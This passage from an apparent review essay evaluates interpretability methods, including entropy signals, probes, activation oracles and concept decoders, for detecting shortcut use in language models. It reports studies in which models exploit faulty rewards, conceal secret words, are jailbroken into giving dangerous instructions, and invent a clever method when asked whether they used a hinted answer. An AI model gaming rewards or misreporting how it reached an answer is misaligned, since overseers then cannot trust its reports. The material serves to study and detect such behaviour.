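If scores are ambiguous, it is natural to look for signs of a shortcut in the model's internal computation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, start from the idea that a model using a shortcut has settled on its answer before it begins to reason. They cut off the model's written reasoning after each step, make it answer at once, and calculate how its probability is spread over the possible next tokens. The measure is the negative entropy,

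C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero when all the probability is on one token and falls as the probability spreads out. A high average over the steps means that the model committed early.

The researchers tested three small models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, on mathematics and on questions about what a piece of code does. They used three kinds of shortcuts. In the first, the prompt attributed the right answer to a Stanford professor. In the second, the model trained on problems that contained the answer in disguise, for instance as the question's number. In the third, the program that rewarded the model during training also accepted certain wrong answers, such as any number divisible by five.

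| Shortcut | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, code |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stated by a professor | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Answer hidden in the prompt | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Faulty reward | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

The ranges cover the three models. Early commitment is therefore a good sign of a shortcut in mathematics but a mediocre one in code, where answers are longer.

GPT-4o, which read only the written reasoning, did worse than the new method in nearly every setting. Its F1 was between 0.59 and 0.66 in mathematics, and as low as 0.22 on code with a hidden answer. But if half the answers came from shortcuts, calling every answer a shortcut would give an F1 of 0.67. Some of the new method's own scores on code, such as 0.63 with a stated answer, would also fall below that baseline.

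The labels also limit what the study can establish. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. The new signal therefore predicts the result of an ablation and has the same weaknesses, including that answers can change by chance. With the faulty reward, an honest mistake that happened to be divisible by five would also count as a shortcut.

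A model may also commit early because the problem is easy. A good player of the dictionary game, for example, would know "orchard" as soon as it read "fruit trees". This is less of a concern for the researchers' experiments, which used difficult mathematics problems. Early commitment can reveal a cue that settles the answer, but probably not a hint that only narrows the choice. If a model were guessing among four nouns and gave each a probability of 25 per cent, its entropy would be 2 bits, and it would look undecided to the end.

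### Predicting sensitivity from internal states

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tried to predict from a model's internal states whether an irrelevant detail would affect it. They wrote four versions of each of 155 physics problems, changing only the irrelevant detail. In one problem, the task is to calculate an object's kinetic energy, and the laboratory floor measures 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, depending on the version. They used an algebra program to prove that the detail could not change the answer to any of the problems.

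Qwen2.5-7B answered all four versions of that problem correctly, but the probability it gave to the right answer was 2.8 times lower with the largest floor than with the smallest. A problem counted as "sensitive" if the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. By this measure, 50 per cent of the problems were sensitive for Qwen and 23 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The answer can stay right while the model's confidence shifts, so accuracy alone would miss such effects, and sensitivity is a much weaker finding than reliance on a shortcut.

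A probe on Qwen's internal state at the end of the prompt predicted which problems were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.76. The comparisons make this less remarkable:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Model's uncertainty about its next token | 0.727 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Probe trained to predict whether the answer is right | 0.766 |

With 135 problems, the difference between the sensitivity probe and the uncertainty measure was well within the margin of error. A probe trained only to predict whether the model would answer correctly did just as well. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how difficult the problems are, although the sensitivity probe kept an AUROC of 0.738 after the researchers removed the part that the correctness probe explained. They also chose the best of 28 layers, which inflates the result a little. When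 they held out a whole area of physics, the AUROC was 0.750, but probes trained on shuffled labels did well often enough that this could be chance. Mishra and colleagues do not claim that the probe works on new areas.

Changing the internal states gave firmer evidence. The researchers disabled four attention heads, components that pass information between words, in one layer of Qwen. On 20 strongly sensitive problems, the drop in probability disappeared and often reversed. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, and accuracy on other problems stayed the same. This shows that these heads contribute to the sensitivity, which a probe's success alone could not show. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a third model, so it is not a general method for finding shortcuts.

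### Probes that barely react to false training

A probe meant to show whether a fine-tuned model has learned its task is worth testing on a model that has learned nonsense. In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, once with the real answers and once with random noun phrases as answers. They then trained probes on each version to predict parts of speech and the types of names.

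| Model | F1 on SQuAD | Part-of-speech probe | Name probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | – | 96.1 | 93.0 |
| Fine-tuned on real answers | 81.9 | 95.3 | 92.4 |
| Fine-tuned on random answers | 7.4 | 91.7 | 86.8 |

The model trained on random answers was useless at answering questions, but its part-of-speech probing score fell by fewer than five points. A high probing score is therefore no evidence that a fine-tuned model does its task properly. The grammatical information comes from the original training and can remain in the network whether or not the model uses it.

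The drop is also small partly because of the data. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried a rule that looks up each test item in the training data, copies its tag, and guesses if the item is new. It scored 88.7 on parts of speech without any language model. Against this baseline, the corrected score falls from 65 per cent for the original BERT to 27 per cent for the model trained on random answers, so the small drop removes more than half of the probe's advantage over the rule.

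The researchers found a similar problem when they tested a skill that the task requires. Quoref's questions require a reader to work out whom a word such as "he" refers to. The researchers removed the questions that a simple rule could answer, or that a model could still answer after they scrambled the pronouns. On the remaining questions, a fully fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 38.4, and a version with only the final layers trained had 6.8. Yet probes for this skill scored 83.1 and 81.7, a difference within the variation between runs.

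A probe that always answered "no" when asked whether two phrases refer to the same thing would be right 78 per cent of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. When the researchers scored the two kinds of pair separately, the best fine-tuned model gained 13 points on pairs that refer to the same thing and lost about one point on the others. They concluded that fine-tuning had improved the skill and that the overall score had hidden the improvement. That may be right, but a probe that had only become more likely to answer "yes" would also gain on the first group and lose on the second.

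## Do models fine-tuned to read activations pass the same tests?

A probe can only choose among labels that a researcher fixed in advance. Some researchers instead fine-tune a language model to answer questions in words about another model's internal states (activations). The fine-tuned model, or reader, is usually a copy of the model that produced the activations, called the subject, with a small trained add-on.

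Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, run the subject on a text, record its activations at one layer, and insert them at marked places in the reader's prompt. At each of these places, the reader's own activation *h* becomes

*h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *v* is the subject's activation and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The scaling gives *v* the same weight whatever its original size. A question in plain words follows, such as whether the text is positive. The reader learned from about a million examples. Some asked about the subject's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words just before or after the ones whose activations it had received. This last kind trains the reader to recover text, so it may be able to answer a question from the subject's input alone.

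### What a reader can score without any insight into the subject

Suppose the subject is the model that plays the dictionary game. It has read "a piece of land planted with fruit trees", and the designer asks a reader which of the four nouns the subject is about to choose. The reader answers "orchard". It may have detected the subject's choice, or it may have recovered the words "fruit trees" from the activations and matched the definition itself, which researchers call text inversion. "Orchard" may also have been a common answer in the reader's training data.

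| Baseline | Input | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | the list of four nouns | nothing up to 25% |
| Reader without activations | the question | the wording or the usual answers are enough |
| Reader with activations from unrelated text | the question and irrelevant activations | the same, tested in the familiar format |
| Model with the visible text | the definition and the question | the answer follows from the text |

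Here the question serves as the hint, and the second and third rows are hint-only baselines. Deleting the activations makes the prompt unfamiliar to the model, as deleting the definition did. Replacing them with irrelevant activations avoids this problem.

The chance baseline depends on whether the reader has a list of possible answers. A blind guess almost never succeeds if the reader must produce a word freely. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four readers on finding a secret word. All four were more accurate when the researchers scored each word on a known list than when the reader wrote its own answer. Part of this gain may come from the list, so the two scores need different baselines.

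The most useful items are those that the subject gets wrong. If the subject is about to choose "island" and the reader outputs the correct answer, "orchard", the reader has solved the definition instead of reporting the subject's choice.

### Comparing readers with models that see the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tests whether readers report anything beyond the subject's input. It uses a benchmark from earlier work in which the subject reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the reader must name that country's currency. Other questions concern foods, athletes, products and stars. For the baseline, the same language model received the text itself instead of activations.

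| | Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned reader | activations | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained reader | activations | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model | text | 64% | 68% |

On average, the fine-tuned readers did no better than the ordinary models. The Llama reader was significantly better on the two questions about athletes, by seven and eight points, but significantly worse on the question about where foods come from.

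The untrained reader's scores overstate its accuracy. It gave one answer for each layer into which the researchers inserted the activation, and got a point if any of them was right. On questions about athletes' sports, it scored 73 per cent this way but only 16 per cent when it gave one answer from one layer's activation.

A reader doesn't receive the text, so Li and colleagues also checked whether enough of the text could be recovered from the activations to do the task. They trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. The Llama averaged 64 per cent, the same as the fine-tuned reader. Reconstructing the text could therefore explain the reader's average, but not why it did better on athletes. The result doesn't show that the reader works this way, just as a successful partial-input baseline doesn't show that the full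 model ignores the rest of its input.

To test readers on questions that the text alone can't answer, the researchers fine-tuned subject models on biographies of made-up people and then showed them a person's name. In the original version, the facts fit the name's apparent origin. In a second version they shuffled the facts, and in a third they invented the answers too. The table compares the text-only model with the fine-tuned reader on two of the six questions.

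| Biographies | Country, text only | Country, reader | Board game, text only | Board game, reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 72% | 11% | 42% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Invented answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reader seemed to get information from the activations on the original version, where it named the right country twice as often as the text-only model, but this advantage vanished once the name no longer suggested the answer. Even when the activations came from a subject that had learned the shuffled facts, the readers' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. The text-only baseline was also too weak, partly because that model tended to give long answers and the researchers checked only the first 20 tokens.

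Li and colleagues then reversed the test by teaching a reader invented facts, with at most ten possible answers per question, and giving it activations from a subject that had never learned them. The reader was right 27 per cent of the time on average, compared with 24 per cent in the test where the subject did know such facts, so its score hardly depended on what the subject knew. They expected a faithful reader to score zero, which is too strict because guessing among ten answers would score 10 per cent. All of these models had only about 8 billion parameters, so larger readers might do better.

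### Replies from the developers

Karvonen and colleagues addressed the objection by building their own version of the shuffled biographies. On open models, an untrained reader scored about 5 per cent and a fully trained one about 14 per cent. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given answer, so always giving the same answer would typically score 3 to 5 per cent. The trained reader scored higher than that, but only about 9 per cent after correcting for the untrained reader's score. A reader for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent, although adding more kinds of training data made no measurable difference there.

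The subjects answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about these facts but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may be hard to find in the activations. The claim that a reader can report facts absent from the input holds in this test, but the effect is small for open models.

The developers' results on secret words are stronger. Each of 20 subject models had learned to help a user guess a word without saying it. Without a list of candidates, the reader named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of interpreting activations. Guessing at random from a list of the 20 words would score 5 per cent. On two of the three kinds of secrets tested, the reader matched or beat the best method that only prompts the subject. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the reader often guesses wrongly and answers even when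 its confidence is low.

In the follow-up paper *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), including Karvonen, accept that text inversion makes readers hard to evaluate. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a subject model's written reasoning in two and ask questions about the second part that were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first. They trained the reader on activations from the first part. This makes text inversion less useful, but the reader may still be able to answer by guessing how the argument continues, so the test needs a text-only baseline.

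Bauer and colleagues report such a comparison for questions about why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original reader scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, which was higher than Qwen3-8B's score with the full text. The reader scored 1.26 when it had only the last token's activation.

A reader can also score at chance even when its probabilities contain information about the right answer. On a test for flattery, the original reader tended to answer "No" and was right 50 per cent of the time. But its AUROC was 0.83, which means it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct than when "No" was.

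On the secret-word task, sampling ten answers per item and keeping only items where at least eight agreed raised accuracy from 47 to 94 per cent, but discarded four fifths of the items. This filter removes unstable guesses, though a reader that consistently recovered the text would also pass it.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes newer readers that are trained to write descriptions a second model can use to reconstruct the activations. Restating the input text could help with that task too, so this training does not by itself remove the confound.

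### Holding the visible text fixed

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, designed a more direct control. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. "Cooperative" copies give clues about the word, while "strict" copies also learned to refuse attempts to extract it. They recorded activations from the copies' replies under five conditions and asked reader models to name the secret word.

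They compared three kinds of reader: a general one trained on the original Qwen3-8B, one trained on a subject with a different secret word, and one trained on a subject with the same word. The table gives the share of exact answers for cooperative subjects fine-tuned only on the word game, averaged over the five words.

| Condition | Subject's reply | General reader | Trained on another word | Trained on the same word |
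|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | a clue to the word | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Refusal | a response to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Thinking | a response to a request to think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Same text | a fixed phrase such as "I understand." | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Off-topic | an answer to an unrelated question, such as 15 times 27 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the hint condition, a reader could recover a clue about trees in autumn and work out "leaf" from the text. In the same-text condition, all subjects receive the same request for a hint and the researchers supply the same neutral replies, so the text is the same whatever the secret word. A model that saw only this text could not vary its answers with the secret word, so its success rates on the five words could add up to at most 100 per cent, an average of 20 per cent. The general reader averaged 68 per cent,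 so it must have used something in the activations that is not in the text. The off-topic condition is a baseline, and the zeros there show that the readers do not name these words out of habit.

This result is the strongest evidence in these studies that a reader can recover information that isn't in the visible text, but it depends on the subject. With strict subjects fine-tuned only on the word game, the general reader found the word 44 per cent of the time in the hint condition and only 2 per cent in the same-text condition.

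A reader trained on a particular subject became worse at finding that subject's word. The paper presents its main comparison (94, 71 and 35 per cent) as an average over the conditions, but its detailed results show that these figures are for hints alone. Averaged over all five conditions, the three readers score 64, 35 and 14 per cent.

Both specially trained readers score near zero in the same-text row, so we can't tell from it whether this disadvantage persists without clues. Scores are high enough to compare on subjects whose fine-tuning data were half ordinary conversation. With the text fixed, the three readers scored 84, 33 and 15 per cent on these subjects, so the disadvantage remains. A plausible reason is that the secret word was there throughout the reader's training but was never the answer to a question, so the reader learned to ignore it.

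A subject hiding both "leaf" and "moon" provides a further check, because the readers then receive identical activations. In the hint condition, they gave the two words these average probabilities:

| Reader | Leaf | Moon |
|---|---|---|
| General | 6.0% | 32.0% |
| Trained on "leaf" | 1.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on "moon" | 6.9% | 14.3% |

The "leaf" reader's probability was 82 per cent lower than the general reader's for "leaf" and 25 per cent lower for "moon". The "moon" reader's was 55 per cent lower for "moon" and slightly higher for "leaf". Each reader therefore had the larger percentage drop on its own word. The general reader is the right baseline because "moon" was easier to find from the start. The paper also states that the "moon" reader gives "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", but the paper's figures contradict this.

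Bersia and Gaintseva also trained probes on the subjects' activations. The probes identified the secret word at least 98 per cent of the time in every condition, even off-topic, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. But the training and test data both included examples from the same fine-tuned copies, so, as the researchers point out, a probe could be identifying the copy instead of the word.

### Explaining a model's own features

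In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) mainly test readers that have no input text to recover. The reader receives a feature, which is a single direction in the subject model's activations, and must describe what activates it. For a feature that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good answer is "city names".

A reader could still repeat descriptions from its training data, so the researchers included a nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies the description of the most similar training feature. They also tried readers built from models other than the subject, Llama-3.1-8B. The first score rates how close a description is to the reference, and the second measures how well it predicts where in a text the activation is strong. Both have a maximum of 100.

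| Reader | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, converter trained first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The fine-tuned subject beats the nearest-neighbour baseline by 18 points on new features and 11 on whole activations, so it does more than copy the closest example.

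The evidence that a model has privileged access to its own computations is weaker. Two closely related models explained new features as well as the subject did. The 70-billion-parameter model needs a converter to translate the subject's activations into its own format, and training the converter beforehand raised the model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. At least part of the subject's advantage therefore seems to come from having a compatible format. Li and colleagues also found that reader models do better the more closely they resemble the subject.

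### Predictive concept decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, place a bottleneck between the subject and the reader. An encoder reduces the activations for each token to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, without seeing the question. A decoder then answers the question from these concepts. They compared the decoder with a reader that has no bottleneck and with asking the subject directly. The decoder's training questions left out users' gender and age. On these, it did about as well as the reader without a bottleneck if it had first been trained on enough web text. A version whose encoder came from a sparse autoencoder did poorly.

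In one experiment, the subject had to name, for example, the 9,950th prime number, and the prompt contained the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the subject tended to invent a clever method. The decoder and the other reader mentioned the hint much more often. But the activations they received came from text containing the hint, and the reader without a bottleneck quoted the number in one reply. Text inversion is enough to explain such answers. A better control would add the same hint to questions that the subject can answer without it and check whether the reader still reports a shortcut.

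The researchers also tested prompts that trick the subject into giving dangerous instructions. On average, the decoder recognised the harmful request more often than the subject did, even when the subject had a transcript. The subject with a transcript is a useful text-only baseline, but a weak one, because the trick had already worked on it. A stronger model with the same transcript might do better than both the decoder and the subject.

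In a third test, the subject refused harmful requests, and the decoder cited legal liability in about half the cases. Huang and colleagues found support for this in the encoder, where a concept involving legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 cases. But the concept's description also mentions full stops, so this supports the decoder's explanation only if the concept is much rarer on harmless prompts.

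The test with injected concepts controls for the text much better, because the subject always received only the message "Hi." The researchers added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to the subject's activations. The decoder named the concept far more often than the subject or the reader without a bottleneck did. Text inversion cannot explain this result, but an injected concept may be easier to identify than one that the subject computed for itself.
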